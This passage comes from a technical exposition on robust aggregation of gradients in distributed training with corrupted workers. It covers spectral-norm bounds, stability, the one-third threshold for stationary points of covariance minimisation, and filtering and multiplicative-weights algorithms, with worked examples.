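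A more careful proof could not remove the factor of four for this rule. Suppose two of the eight honest workers send −1 and six send 0, while the two corrupted workers send a number very slightly below 1. The honest mean is −0.25 and the honest variance is 3/16. Dropping the two −1s leaves slightly less spread than dropping the corrupted values, so the server drops the −1s and outputs almost 0.25. The squared error is almost 0.25, which is 4/3 of the honest variance and equals the bound's coefficient, 4f/(n − 2f). An output of 0 would have been half as far from the honest mean, whichever pair was corrupted. The rule doubles the distance, and so quadruples the squared error, because it keeps one pair and drops the other even when the two choices leave almost the same spread.

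### Why the spectral norm and not the trace

The aggregation error is a single vector, so it points in one direction, and the proof only uses the variance in that direction. The trace adds up the variances in all d directions, including the d − 1 orthogonal to the error, which is why trace-based error bounds have an extra factor of √d.

The choice also affects which workers the server keeps. In the earlier example with a million parameters and Gaussian noise, a tenth of the workers moved the plain average by about 100 by all sending the same vector at distance 1,000. If there are enough workers for the honest variance to be close to 1 in every direction, this attack also raises the variance along the direction of the shift from 1 to about 90,000, so the server can easily detect it from the spectral norm.

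Every gradient, honest or corrupted, lies about 1,000 from the honest mean, so the average squared distance from that mean is a million. The average squared distance from the aggregate is lower by the square of the shift, so the trace falls to 990,000. A server that minimised the trace would have no reason to exclude the corrupted workers.

Statisticians had earlier minimised the determinant of the weighted covariance over the same set of weights, a method called the minimum covariance determinant. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt note that it gives consistent answers when the coordinates are stretched or rotated, but that computing it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. It also would not help with large models. The determinant is the product of the variances along d perpendicular directions, and when n is at most d, n gradients have zero variance along at least one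 of them, so the determinant is zero for every weighting.

Having few workers also weakens the claim that the spectral norm makes the error independent of d. The factor √(f/(n − 2f)) contains no d, but ‖C‖ can depend on it. If 20 honest workers send gradients with standard Gaussian noise in a million coordinates, their deviations are nearly perpendicular, and ‖C‖, the largest variance in any direction, is about d/(n − f), or 50,000. With ten corrupted workers among 30, the bound is then about 447. Using the trace in both places would give 2,000.

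The bound of 447 on the error from corruption is only about twice the ordinary sampling error. The honest mean itself misses the true gradient by about √(d/(n − f)), or 224, because 20 samples cannot average out that much noise. To bring the error down to the order of √ε standard deviations, robust estimation needs at least about d/ε samples, and according to the University of Washington notes, this many are necessary even when nobody is corrupted. Each worker counts as one sample here, so a model with a million parameters and ε = 0.1 would need about ten million workers.

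### Lighter tails and a smaller error

When ε is small, the factor √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) is close to √ε, so it is about a tenth when 1% of workers are corrupted. The order √ε is the best possible if the only assumption is a bound on the variance. Such a bound still allows 1% of the honest gradients to lie about ten standard deviations from the mean, and dropping them would shift the average by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

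Many distributions have lighter tails than bounded variance alone guarantees. In a Gaussian distribution, the highest 1% of values begin 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and removing them moves the mean by only 0.027 standard deviations. Under bounded variance alone, the shift could be as large as 0.1. The highest fraction ε of Gaussian values lies around √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations above the mean, so removing it moves the mean by roughly ε√(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations.

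A server can benefit from this only if the variance is also predictable. In the ten-gradient example, replacing two honest 0s with corrupted values reduced the honest workers' contribution to the variance from 1 to 2/3, so the corrupted workers could add as much as 1/3 before the server dropped them. If removing honest gradients hardly changes the variance, corrupted workers can add much less before the server drops them.

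Researchers in robust statistics combine these two requirements in a condition called stability. A set of honest gradients is (ε, δ)-stable around a point μ if the following holds in every direction, whichever fraction of at most ε someone deletes:

- the mean of the remaining gradients is within δ of μ, and
- their average squared distance from μ is within δ²/ε of 1.

The second part assumes that the gradients, after rescaling, have a variance of about 1 in every direction. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), every robust mean estimation algorithm known at the time used this condition or a variant of it.

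Stability limits the error because, as before, corrupted gradients can't move the mean far without adding variance. To move the mean by s, a fraction ε of corrupted gradients must add about s²/ε to the variance, while deleting honest gradients lowers it by only about δ²/ε. If the server accepts no more variance than it would expect from honest gradients, s can be at most a constant times δ. If it accepts variance as large as 1 + λ, the textbook chapter proves that the error is at most of order δ + √(ελ).

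The size of δ depends on the tails. The last column of this table leaves out constant factors, so it only compares the rates.

| Assumption about the honest gradients | δ, up to a constant | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.10 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, tails as light as a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |

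Ignoring logarithmic factors, these rates need on the order of d/ε samples for the first row and d/ε² for the last. In the first row, the whole sample may not be stable, because a few extreme values can appear by chance. But *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) and the textbook chapter both state that it very probably contains a large stable subset, and the rest can be counted as corrupted in the analysis.

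Oliveira and colleagues prove stability at the best possible rate for every degree of tail heaviness from bounded variance upwards. Their weighting methods reach that rate even if the operator doesn't know how heavy the tails are, provided the trimmed fraction stays below one third. But either the operator must know the honest covariance, or the honest variance must be the same in every direction.

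Without this knowledge, an extra error of order √(ε‖Σ‖) remains even if the honest distribution, whose covariance is Σ, has light tails. The spectral norm measures spread only in the direction where it is largest. Suppose the honest variance is 1 in one direction and 0.25 in another. Corrupted workers can add nearly 0.75 to the variance in the second direction without increasing the spectral norm, which is enough to move the mean by about √(0.75ε). Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that a large class of efficient algorithms cannot avoid this error unless the number of samples grows with the square of d.

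Gradients from real models seldom vary equally in all directions, and the server does not know their covariance in advance. A small group of honest workers with unusual data, such as hospitals that treat a rare disease, can also produce a distant cluster of gradients, which an assumption of light tails would rule out. The √ε rate is therefore safer to expect in distributed training.

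## When minimising the weighted covariance finds good weights

The error bounds for a server that minimises the spread assume that it solves one optimisation problem exactly:

minimise ‖C_w‖ over all weights w in the capped simplex.

In practice the server would use local search, which starts from some weights, such as equal ones, and makes small changes that reduce ‖C_w‖ until no small change does. Because ‖C_w‖ is not a convex function of the weights, the search can stop before it reaches the minimum, at weights that still include corrupted workers. How much harm this does depends on ε, with a threshold at one third.

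### A centre that moves with the weights

Along a fixed unit vector v, the weighted variance is

vᵀC_w v = w₁(v·g₁)² + … + wₙ(v·gₙ)² − (v·g_w)².

All the terms except the last are linear in the weights. The last subtracts the square of a linear function, which makes the variance concave. It appears because the server measures spread around its own aggregate g_w, which changes with the weights. If the server measured spread around a fixed point, the variance along each direction would be linear in the weights, and the problem would be convex because a maximum of linear functions is convex. With a moving centre, ‖C_w‖ is a maximum of concave functions, which is in general neither convex nor concave.

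The weighted variance is not convex in the weights, even with three workers and one parameter. Suppose the workers send 0, 1 and 10, and f = 1. Weighting the first two equally gives a variance of 0.25, and weighting the last two equally gives 20.25. Halfway between these weightings, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the variance is 16.5. A convex function could be at most 10.25 there, the average of 0.25 and 20.25.

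### Where local search can stop

Let v be the direction in which the gradients spread most under the current weights, and give each worker the score

sᵢ = (v·(gᵢ − g_w))²,

its squared distance from the aggregate along v. Moving a little weight from worker j to worker i changes the variance along v at the rate sᵢ − sⱼ. Local search therefore moves weight from workers with high scores to workers with low ones.

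It stops at a stationary point, where no permitted small move lowers ‖C_w‖ to first order. If only one direction has the largest spread, this means that

w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≤ p₁s₁ + … + pₙsₙ for every p in the capped simplex.

When the scores are fixed, the best capped weighting gives no weight to the f workers with the highest scores. So, apart from ties, a weighting is a stationary point exactly when it gives no weight to the f gradients furthest from its weighted mean along the direction in which the weighted gradients spread most. A weighting that averages the honest workers may meet this condition, but so may one whose mean corrupted workers have pulled towards themselves.

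### The bound below one third

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt proved that when ε is below 1/3, every stationary point satisfies

‖C_w‖ ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε))² · (the minimum of ‖C_w‖ over the capped simplex).

The proof compares a stationary weighting w with any other capped weighting p. The variance along v under w is ‖C_w‖ = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. By stationarity, this is at most p₁s₁ + … + pₙsₙ.

This second sum measures the spread of p around g_w, which is the wrong centre for p. The average squared distance from a wrong centre equals the variance plus the squared distance between the two centres, so

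‖C_w‖ ≤ ‖C_p‖ + ‖g_w − g_p‖².

The bound on how far apart two capped averages can be then limits the last term. Write x for √‖C_w‖, y for √‖C_p‖ and a for ε/(1 − 2ε). That bound gives ‖g_w − g_p‖² ≤ a(x + y)², and therefore

x² − y² ≤ a(x + y)².

Dividing by x + y leaves x − y ≤ a(x + y), or x(1 − a) ≤ y(1 + a). If a < 1, which is equivalent to ε < 1/3, then x/y is at most (1 + a)/(1 − a), which simplifies to (1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε). Squaring gives the theorem.

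Since p can be any capped weighting, it can also be the ideal one, whose covariance is the honest covariance C. Combining the two bounds then limits the aggregation error at any stationary point:

‖g_w − ḡ‖ ≤ (2√(ε(1 − 2ε))/(1 − 3ε)) · √‖C‖.

| Corrupted fraction ε | Largest ratio of ‖C_w‖ to its minimum | Error bound at a stationary point | Error bound at the exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
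| 0.2 | 4 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 6.93 | 1.73 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations of the honest gradients along the direction in which they vary most. Stopping at a stationary point weakens the guarantee only slightly when 10% of the workers are corrupted, but makes it four times weaker when 30% are.

For small ε the ratio is about 1 + 4ε, which is close enough to 1 to preserve the smaller errors that light tails allow. If the honest variance is about 1 in every direction, an excess of 4ε in the spectral norm adds only O(ε) to the error.

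A variation on an earlier example with ten workers shows that the ratio cannot be improved. Two honest workers send −1, six send 0, and two corrupted workers send 2. Suppose the server keeps the zeros and the twos. Its aggregate is 0.5, and both the twos and the dropped −1s are 1.5 away from it, so this is a stationary point. The variance is 0.75, four times the honest variance of 0.1875. The error is also 0.75, or 1.73 honest standard deviations, so the example attains both values in the table's second row.

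If the corrupted workers send 1.9 instead, the dropped −1s are strictly further from the aggregate than any value the server has kept. The weighting is then a local minimum, meaning every small permitted change increases the variance. A server that found the global minimum would drop the corrupted workers if they sent anything above 1. If they send 3, their values are the furthest from the aggregate, so local search also drops them.

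### Three workers at one third

With three workers and f = 1, the corrupted fraction is exactly 1/3. In an example from Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, the honest workers send 0 and 1, and the corrupted worker sends an arbitrarily large number a. Suppose the server gives no weight to the worker that sent 0 and half the weight to each of the others. The aggregate is then (1 + a)/2, which is (a − 1)/2 away from each of the two values the server kept and (a + 1)/2 away from the one it dropped.

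Moving a little weight back to the dropped worker therefore raises the variance, at the rate

((a + 1)/2)² − ((a − 1)/2)² = a.

The weighting is therefore a local minimum for every a above 1. The honest mean is 1/2, so the error is a/2. If a is 1,000, the server outputs 500.5.

Corrupted workers can hold half the weight once they make up a third of all workers. They can then pull the aggregate halfway towards their own gradients, however far away those are, and an honest gradient on the other side can look like the outlier. In the ten-worker pattern, with a general corrupted fraction ε and corrupted workers sending b, the bad weighting is stationary whenever b(1 − 3ε) ≤ 1 − ε. This condition limits b when ε < 1/3 and holds for every positive b when ε ≥ 1/3.

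This limit comes from local search, not from the data. When a = 1,000, the three possible pairs have variances 0.25, 249,500.25 and 250,000, so comparing them identifies the honest pair. The guarantee for the exact minimum also remains finite for every ε below one half.

The local minimum in this example is also very shallow. If the server moves 0.0005 of the weight from the corrupted worker to the one that sent 0, the variance rises by 0.25, but as more weight moves the same way, it falls to the honest pair's 0.25. A server that starts from equal weights does not get stuck at this minimum. Its aggregate is about 334 and the corrupted value is 666 away, so the first step takes weight from the corrupted worker. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt show that with a suitable start and carefully chosen steps, a form of gradient descent works for every ε below one half.

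### Stopping near a stationary point

A computer rarely reaches an exact stationary point. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt therefore relax the condition, so that the server's total score may be up to 1 + α times that of the best weighting, plus a constant β. If ε is below 1/(3 + α), the spectral norm is still at most a constant factor times its minimum, plus a term proportional to β. With α = 0.1, the threshold for ε falls from 0.333 to 0.323.

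Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, independently proved a similar result with the looser cap 1/((1 − 2ε)n), for Gaussian samples with variance 1 in every direction. With roughly d/ε² samples, any approximately stationary point estimates the mean to within order ε√log(1/ε), the same rate as the best efficient methods. Any starting point works if ε is small enough, whereas many other non-convex problems can be solved only from a special or random one.

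The spectral norm is important to this result. In robust linear regression, a similar approach minimises a measure based on fourth powers of the data instead of squares. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt found that this minimisation problem can have arbitrarily bad stationary points even as ε approaches zero.

### A convex problem the server cannot see

The theorem describes where local search can stop, but not why it makes progress before then. Oliveira and colleagues later explained that progress using a convex problem that the server cannot observe.

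The analysis assumes that the honest gradients are independent samples from a distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and it caps each weight at 1/(n − k), where k is slightly larger than f. If μ were known, the server could measure the gradients' spread around μ under weights w. Let F(w) be the largest amount, over all directions, by which this spread exceeds the variance given by Σ. F is convex because μ does not depend on w.

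F also rises steeply as the aggregate moves away from its value at the minimum. Let w* be the weights that minimise F, and let D be the distance between the server's aggregate and the aggregate under w*. Then

F(w) ≥ F(w*) + ((1 − ε)/ε) · (D − r)² whenever D is larger than r.

Here ε is the trimmed fraction k/n, and r is of the same order as the unavoidable statistical error. The growth constant (1 − ε)/ε = (n − k)/k comes from the weight cap. As before, corrupted workers with total weight b who move the aggregate by s add about s²/b to the spread. Since the cap limits b to at most k/(n − k), the added spread is at least about s²(n − k)/k.

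The server has to use scores measured from its own aggregate instead of μ, and this hides part of the growth in two ways. When D is much larger than r, each costs about D²:

- The current weights have a smaller spread around their own aggregate than around μ, so they seem better than they are.
- The weights w* have a larger spread around the server's aggregate than around their own, so they seem worse than they are.

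The scores therefore favour moving towards w* by at least about

((1 − ε)/ε − 2) · D².

This is positive only if the growth constant exceeds 2, which again means ε < 1/3. The constant is 9 when the server trims a tenth of the weight, 4 when it trims a fifth and 2.33 when it trims three tenths, so little of the advantage remains as the trimmed fraction nears one third. The earlier theorem has the same threshold because subtracting 1 from both sides of (1 − ε)/ε > 2 gives (1 − 2ε)/ε > 1, which is the condition a < 1 in its proof.

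This account measures progress by the distance between aggregates rather than between weightings, so its growth constant does not depend on the number of coordinates or on how far away the corrupted gradients are. But the threshold applies to k, which is larger than f. With 1,000 samples and the earlier settings for k (a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01), the theory covers at most 297 corrupted samples, rather than the 333 it would cover if the threshold applied to f.

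The threshold also falls if the server only approximates the direction of largest spread. If the variance along the direction it uses is at least a fraction 1 − χ of the largest variance, the proof requires ε to be below (1 − χ)/(3 − 2χ), which is 0.321 for χ = 0.1. Oliveira and colleagues do not know whether this reduction is real or only a product of their proof.

They also tested four search methods on 500 Gaussian samples with 5 or 10 coordinates, replacing some of them with copies of a single point at distance 3 from the mean. All four came close to the average of the remaining clean samples when up to 30% were corrupted, and all four failed somewhere between 30% and 40%. This fits the threshold, but it is weak evidence that local minima caused the failures. At 45% and above, the methods found weights whose covariance had a smaller spectral norm than that of the clean samples, so the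 search had succeeded but the wrong weights scored better on the objective. The guarantee for the exact minimum does not rule this out, because at 45% it allows an error of 4.2 standard deviations.

### What remains lost when the honest covariance is unknown

The function F subtracts Σ, which the server usually does not know either. The server can subtract a guess instead, and Oliveira and colleagues show that errors in the guess matter only if they differ between directions. Let τ be the difference between the largest and smallest errors in the guessed variance over all directions, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. The extra error in the mean is then of order √(ετ). If the server subtracts nothing, τ is the difference between the largest and smallest honest variances. It is zero when the variance is the same in every direction, and otherwise it can be as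 large as ‖Σ‖, which gives the extra error of order √ε · √‖Σ‖ mentioned earlier.

If the operator knows only a bound on the variance, this adds no avoidable error, because no method can then beat the order √ε. With lighter tails, it makes the error larger than necessary. Suppose that in one direction 99% of the gradients are honest, with mean 0.05 and variance 0.76, and the other 1% are corrupted and equal −4.95. Together they have mean 0 and variance 1, just like uncorrupted gradients from a standard Gaussian. A server that knew the honest variance was 0.76 would detect the excess. Without that knowledge, the mean and variance look normal, and the server's estimate is off from the honest mean by 0.05, which is half of √ε.

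Researchers use more careful versions of this disguise as evidence that the problem is hard. *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares* (2022) uses one in which, along one unknown direction among many, the averages of the values, their squares and their cubes match those of a standard Gaussian. The resulting lower bounds apply to statistical query algorithms, which, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* explains, can use averages of bounded functions over the distribution but can't look at individual samples. The bounds therefore don't prove that every fast algorithm fails.

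In the 2022 paper, only k of the mean's coordinates are non-zero (this k is unrelated to trimming). About k log(d/k)/ε² samples are enough in principle for an error of order ε. But to bring the error below a small constant times √ε, a statistical query algorithm needs either a number of queries that grows faster than any polynomial or a query so precise that answering it takes about k⁴ samples.

*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) found a similar gap when fitting a linear model to Gaussian data with an unknown covariance. About d/ε² samples contain enough information for an error of order ε, but a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries or about d² samples to do better than order √ε. An efficient method reaches an error of nearly order ε with about d²/ε² samples. The earlier evidence for the mean also suggests that about d² samples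 are needed.

Estimating the covariance first does not seem to avoid this problem. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) gives evidence that efficient methods also need about d² samples to estimate the covariance accurately in every direction, which is about a trillion samples for a model with a million parameters.

More samples may not be enough if the honest gradients are not Gaussian. If their p-th moments are bounded, an exponential-time algorithm can reach an error of order ε^(1 − 1/p), which is smaller than √ε when p is above 2. Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, note that statistical query bounds cannot show whether a fast algorithm could do the same, because they count only queries. A simple algorithm reaches this error with few queries but takes exponential time to process the answers.

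Hopkins and Li instead connect the question to small-set expansion, the problem of telling whether a network contains a small group of nodes with few links to the rest. Many computer scientists suspect that no fast algorithm solves it in general. Existing methods that beat √ε check that the higher moments are small in every direction, and Hopkins and Li show that a fast way to do this for all distributions with bounded moments would also solve small-set expansion. A method that avoids the check might still exist, though they give weaker evidence against that too.

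However, some distributions, including those with independent coordinates and suitably bounded moments, have extra structure that makes the check fast. Sum-of-squares methods use this structure to reach the better rate without knowing the covariance. But according to Oliveira and colleagues, they need a number of samples that grows as d raised to a power proportional to p, which is far too many for gradients with millions of coordinates.

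## Algorithms that compute the weights

Methods that settle for an error of order √ε can be simple and fast. Most of them repeat one short loop:

```
start with wᵢ = 1/n for every worker
repeat:
    compute the aggregate g_w = w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ
    find the unit vector v along which the weighted gradients spread most
    give each worker the score sᵢ = (v·(gᵢ − g_w))²
    compute the weighted variance along v, λ = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ
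    if λ is small enough, stop and return g_w
    lower the weights of workers with high scores
    restore the constraint on the weights
```

If v is exact, λ equals the spectral norm ‖C_w‖. Each round handles a single direction, so when corrupted gradients lie far out in several directions, v changes from round to round.

The stopping rule compares λ with a multiple of an upper bound on the spread of the honest gradients. An operator who has no such bound can fix the number of rounds in advance and keep the weights with the smallest λ, as Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020) do in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*. The main algorithms differ in the last two lines of the loop.

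### Subtract, shift and clip

Projected subgradient descent subtracts a multiple of each score, which gives uᵢ = wᵢ − γsᵢ for a step size γ. The new numbers no longer sum to one, and some may be negative. The server therefore replaces them with the closest weighting in the capped simplex, measured by ordinary Euclidean distance. That weighting always has the form

wᵢ = uᵢ + τ, clipped to lie between 0 and the cap,

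with the same shift τ for every worker. The total never falls as τ rises, so the server can search for the τ that makes the weights sum to one.

Suppose there are five workers and f = 1, so the cap is 0.25, and the server has to project the numbers 0.32, 0.24, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.04. Clipping the first to 0.25 frees 0.07. Sharing this equally among the other four would raise the second to 0.2575, so the server sets that one to 0.25 too. It then adds 0.02 to each of the remaining three, which gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.06.

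*Projection onto the capped simplex* (2015) finds the shift by sorting the numbers and searching over how many end at zero and how many at the cap, which takes on the order of n² operations. *Optirank* (2023), which classifies gene-expression data, uses a method that takes on the order of n log n. With a few hundred workers, either method takes far less time than reading the gradients.

### Multiply, rescale and clip

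The multiplicative weights update reduces each weight by a percentage:

uᵢ = wᵢ(1 − ηsᵢ/ρ).

Here η is at most 1/2, and ρ is at least as large as any score in any round, so no worker loses more than half its weight at once. The server then looks for the capped weighting p with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from u. For weightings that sum to one, this divergence is p₁ log(p₁/u₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/uₙ), and it depends on the ratios between weights instead of their differences. The solution is

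wᵢ = the smaller of the cap and c·uᵢ,

with one factor c for all workers. *Differentially Private Approximation of the John Ellipsoid* (2026) proves this formula for a set of the same shape.

For the same five numbers, the server again clips the first to 0.25. Rescaling the other four to fill the remaining 0.75 would raise the second to 0.265, so the server clips that one to 0.25 as well. The last three sum to 0.44 and must fill 0.5, so c is 1.136. The final weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.227, 0.227 and 0.045.

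Rescaling gives the last worker a weight of 0.045, while the Euclidean projection gives it 0.06. They differ because rescaling preserves the ratios between the weights below the cap, while the projection adds the same amount to each of them. Unlike rescaling, the projection can also make a zero weight positive again.

The algorithm in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) sorts the weights and caps the largest ones one at a time until the rest, once rescaled, fit under the cap. According to *Efficient Online-Bandit Strategies for Minimax Learning Problems* (2021), this kind of procedure takes on the order of n log n operations for n weights, while an older method by Herbster and Warmuth avoids sorting and takes on the order of n.

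### Filtering without a cap

Filtering uses the largest step that keeps every weight non-negative. It multiplies each weight by 1 − sᵢ/s_max, where sᵢ is worker i's score and s_max is the highest score among workers whose weight is still positive. This reduces the highest-scoring worker's weight to zero, and the remaining weights are then rescaled to sum to one. The server doesn't check the weights against the cap.

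Suppose four honest workers send 0, four honest workers send 2, and two corrupted workers send 41. All ten start with weight 0.1, so the aggregate is 9 and the variance is 256.8.

| Value sent | Workers | Score | Weight after lowering | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 81 | 0.0921 | 0.1229 |
| 2 | 4 | 49 | 0.0952 | 0.1271 |
| 41 | 2 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

One step moves the aggregate from 9 to about 1.02, close to the honest mean of 1, and the variance falls to about 1. The workers that sent 2 end with slightly more weight than those that sent 0 because they were closer to the distorted aggregate. Each of them has a weight of 0.127, which exceeds the cap of 0.125.

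On the same data, the other updates can be slower or faster, depending on their settings. Multiplicative weights with η = 1/2 and ρ = 41² only lowers the aggregate to 7.0 in its first round. Projected subgradient descent lowers it to 2.9 with γ = 0.0001, and with γ = 0.0002 it gives every honest worker a weight of 0.125. A large enough subgradient step always gives the f highest-scoring workers zero weight and every other worker the maximum weight. This works well here but can remove honest workers when the aggregate is in the wrong place.

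Filtering controls the distance to the ideal weighting without a cap. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt track the weights before rescaling, which start at 1/n and never increase. They prove that, while λ is above a threshold, each step removes at least as much weight from corrupted workers as from honest ones.

When the variance λ is well above the scatter of the honest gradients around their own mean, corrupted workers lose at least half of the deleted weight. Each worker loses weight in proportion to wᵢsᵢ, its contribution to λ, so it is enough to show that corrupted workers contribute at least half of λ. The corrupted workers' total weight times the distance of their mean from the aggregate equals the same product for the honest workers. If the corrupted workers hold less than half the weight, their mean is therefore further from the aggregate and adds more to λ than the honest mean does. The honest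 workers can then contribute more than half of λ only through their scatter, which is too small when λ is well above it.

Corrupted workers start with a total weight of ε, so honest workers lose at most ε as well. This bounds the total variation distance to the ideal weighting:

- If the filter has deleted at most ε in total, rescaling lifts no honest worker above 1/(n − f). The distance is then the corrupted mass, which is at most ε/(1 − ε).
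- If it has deleted more, the distance is at most the weight that honest workers lost, divided by 1 − ε. This is again at most ε/(1 − ε).

The earlier bound on the distance between two weighted means therefore applies, even though a single weight can be as large as 1/(n − 2f).

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt set the threshold at 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² times the limit on the honest variance. With ε = 0.2 this is 4.4 times the limit, so the filter in the example stops after one step. The guarantee holds for every ε below one half, the best possible breakdown point, but the error bound grows quickly. It is 0.95 honest standard deviations when a tenth of the workers are corrupted, 1.8 when a fifth are, and 9.2 when two fifths are. With two fifths corrupted, the exact minimum of ‖C_w‖ guarantees 2.83. They left open whether an efficient algorithm can match the growth rate of the exact minimum all the way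 to one half.

The argument also depends on starting from equal weights. With badly chosen starting weights, filtering can fail even when ε is well below one third. The guarantee for multiplicative weights with the cap holds for any starting weights, but only when ε is below one third. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt expect that a better analysis would extend it to ε up to one half when the starting weights are equal.

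Filtering with this threshold cannot take advantage of light tails, because the threshold is at least twice the honest variance no matter how small ε is. For honest gradients with variance close to 1 in every direction, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt instead subtract 1 from each score and use the multiplicative update with the cap. This requires on the order of d/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

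### A regret argument for multiplicative weights

Hopkins and colleagues use a standard result about repeated decisions to explain why the capped multiplicative update works. In each round, a player distributes weight over n options, then learns each option's loss and incurs the weighted average. The player's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed weighting. Multiplicative weights keeps the regret small even if an adversary chooses the losses.

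Here the options are the workers and the costs are their scores. Let p be any fixed capped weighting. If every score lies between 0 and ρ, then over T rounds

average of Σwᵢsᵢ ≤ (1 + η) · (average of Σpᵢsᵢ) + ρ·KL(p)/(ηT),

where KL(p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from equal weights. The left side is the average variance that the server measures. With an approximate direction v that captures at least 7/8 of the largest variance, it is at least 7/8 of the average of ‖C_w‖.

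Now let p be the ideal weighting. As in the proof for stationary points, its cost in one round is at most ‖C‖ + ‖g_w − ḡ‖². For ε = 0.1, the bound on the distance between two capped averages gives

‖g_w − ḡ‖² ≤ (‖C_w‖ + ‖C‖)/4.

With η = 1/2, substituting these bounds gives

(7/8) · average ‖C_w‖ ≤ (3/2) · (‖C‖ + (average ‖C_w‖ + ‖C‖)/4) + a term that shrinks as 1/T.

The average of ‖C_w‖ appears on both sides with a larger coefficient on the left, so the right-hand term can be subtracted from both sides. Once T is large enough for the last term to be below ‖C‖, the average is at most 5.75‖C‖. The server returns the round with the smallest ‖C_w‖, which is no larger than the average.

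Hopkins and colleagues use a looser inequality for the distance and get a factor of 60 for ε up to 0.1. At ε = 0.1, this factor guarantees an aggregation error of at most 3.1 honest standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for a factor of 5.75.

The argument also gives the number of rounds. The ideal weighting is close to equal weights, with KL(p) = log(1/(1 − ε)), which is about ε when ε is small. The last term is therefore small after O(ερ/‖C‖) rounds, so the running time depends on ρ, the largest possible score.

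### Four methods and their convergence rates

Oliveira and colleagues compare four versions of the loop. Three are forms of mirror descent, in which each step chooses weights that reduce the total score while staying close to the current weights. These three differ in how they measure closeness. The fourth is the multiplicative weights update.

| Method | Measure of closeness | Optimisation error in the mean after T rounds |
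|---|---|---|
| Projected subgradient descent | Euclidean distance between weightings | proportional to T^(−1/4) |
| Hedge | Kullback–Leibler divergence | proportional to T^(−1/4) |
| Multiplicative weights | Kullback–Leibler divergence, in the projection | proportional to T^(−1/4) |
| Mean-induced mirror descent | mainly the distance between aggregates | proportional to T^(−1/2) |

Hedge multiplies each weight by e^(−γsᵢ), which is close to the multiplicative weights update when steps are small. The error in the table is added to the statistical error, which more rounds do not remove. Halving the table error takes 16 times as many rounds with the slower methods and four times as many with the mean-induced method. The results in the table are for weights averaged over many rounds, and these averages also satisfy the cap because the capped simplex is convex. The mean-induced method also has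 a guarantee for its final weights.

On the full simplex, where one worker may hold all the weight, methods based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence usually beat Euclidean ones by a factor that grows with n. The cap removes this advantage because it keeps every allowed weighting close to equal weights.

The mean-induced method has a faster rate than Hedge, but each step solves a quadratic optimisation problem with an n-by-n matrix, and its recommended setting requires the operator to know the spread of the honest gradients. Its error bound also has a larger constant, so it becomes better than Hedge's only after about (1 + √k·R/σ)⁴ rounds, where k is the number of workers the cap allows the server to remove, R is the length of the longest gradient, and σ is the standard deviation of the honest gradients. With k = 10 and R = 10σ, this is about a million rounds.

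In simulations the advantage appeared much sooner. With the step sizes from the theory and ten coordinates, the mean-induced method converged well within 1,000 rounds, while the other three were still far from their final values. But most of this gap came from overly cautious step sizes. Oliveira and colleagues also tried the other three with a more aggressive schedule that their theory does not cover, starting at 1/2 and halving every 100 rounds. With five coordinates, projected subgradient descent and the mean-induced method then both reached errors of 0.17 to 0.25 within ten rounds, while Hedge and multiplicative weights were still at 0.24 to 0.84 and needed about 100 rounds to catch up.

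### Why very distant gradients slow the search

Multiplicative weights divides every score by ρ, so one very large score makes all the others negligible. Suppose one of the two corrupted workers in the filtering example sends 41 and the other sends a million. Then ρ must be around 10¹². The update roughly halves the weight of the worker at a million each round, so that worker soon has little influence. But the worker at 41 has a score of only about 1,300, and halving its weight takes about a billion rounds. Filtering removes the worker at a million in its first round, recalculates s_max, and removes the worker at 41 in its second.

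Distant gradients can make projected subgradient descent and Hedge take an extremely large number of rounds if these methods scale their steps by the largest possible score. Oliveira and colleagues note that such gradients don't affect the accuracy the methods eventually reach.

Pruning solves this by discarding the most distant gradients before the loop starts. Hopkins and colleagues show that at least (1 − 2ε)n of the gradients lie in some ball of radius r = √(dλ₀/ε), where λ₀ is an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients in any direction. To find them, the server can pick a gradient at random and count how many others lie within 2r of it. If more than half do, it keeps everything within 4r. When ε is below 1/4, the ball also contains more than half of the gradients, so at least one gradient is both in the ball and within 2r of the chosen one. The chosen gradient is therefore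 within 3r of the ball's centre and within 4r of everything in the ball, so the server keeps the whole ball.

After pruning, ρ is of order dλ₀/ε, and multiplicative weights takes only on the order of d rounds. The factor d comes from bounding the trace by d times the spectral norm. When there are fewer workers than coordinates, n − f − 1 can replace d in that bound, so the server can use a smaller radius and the number of rounds grows with n instead of d.

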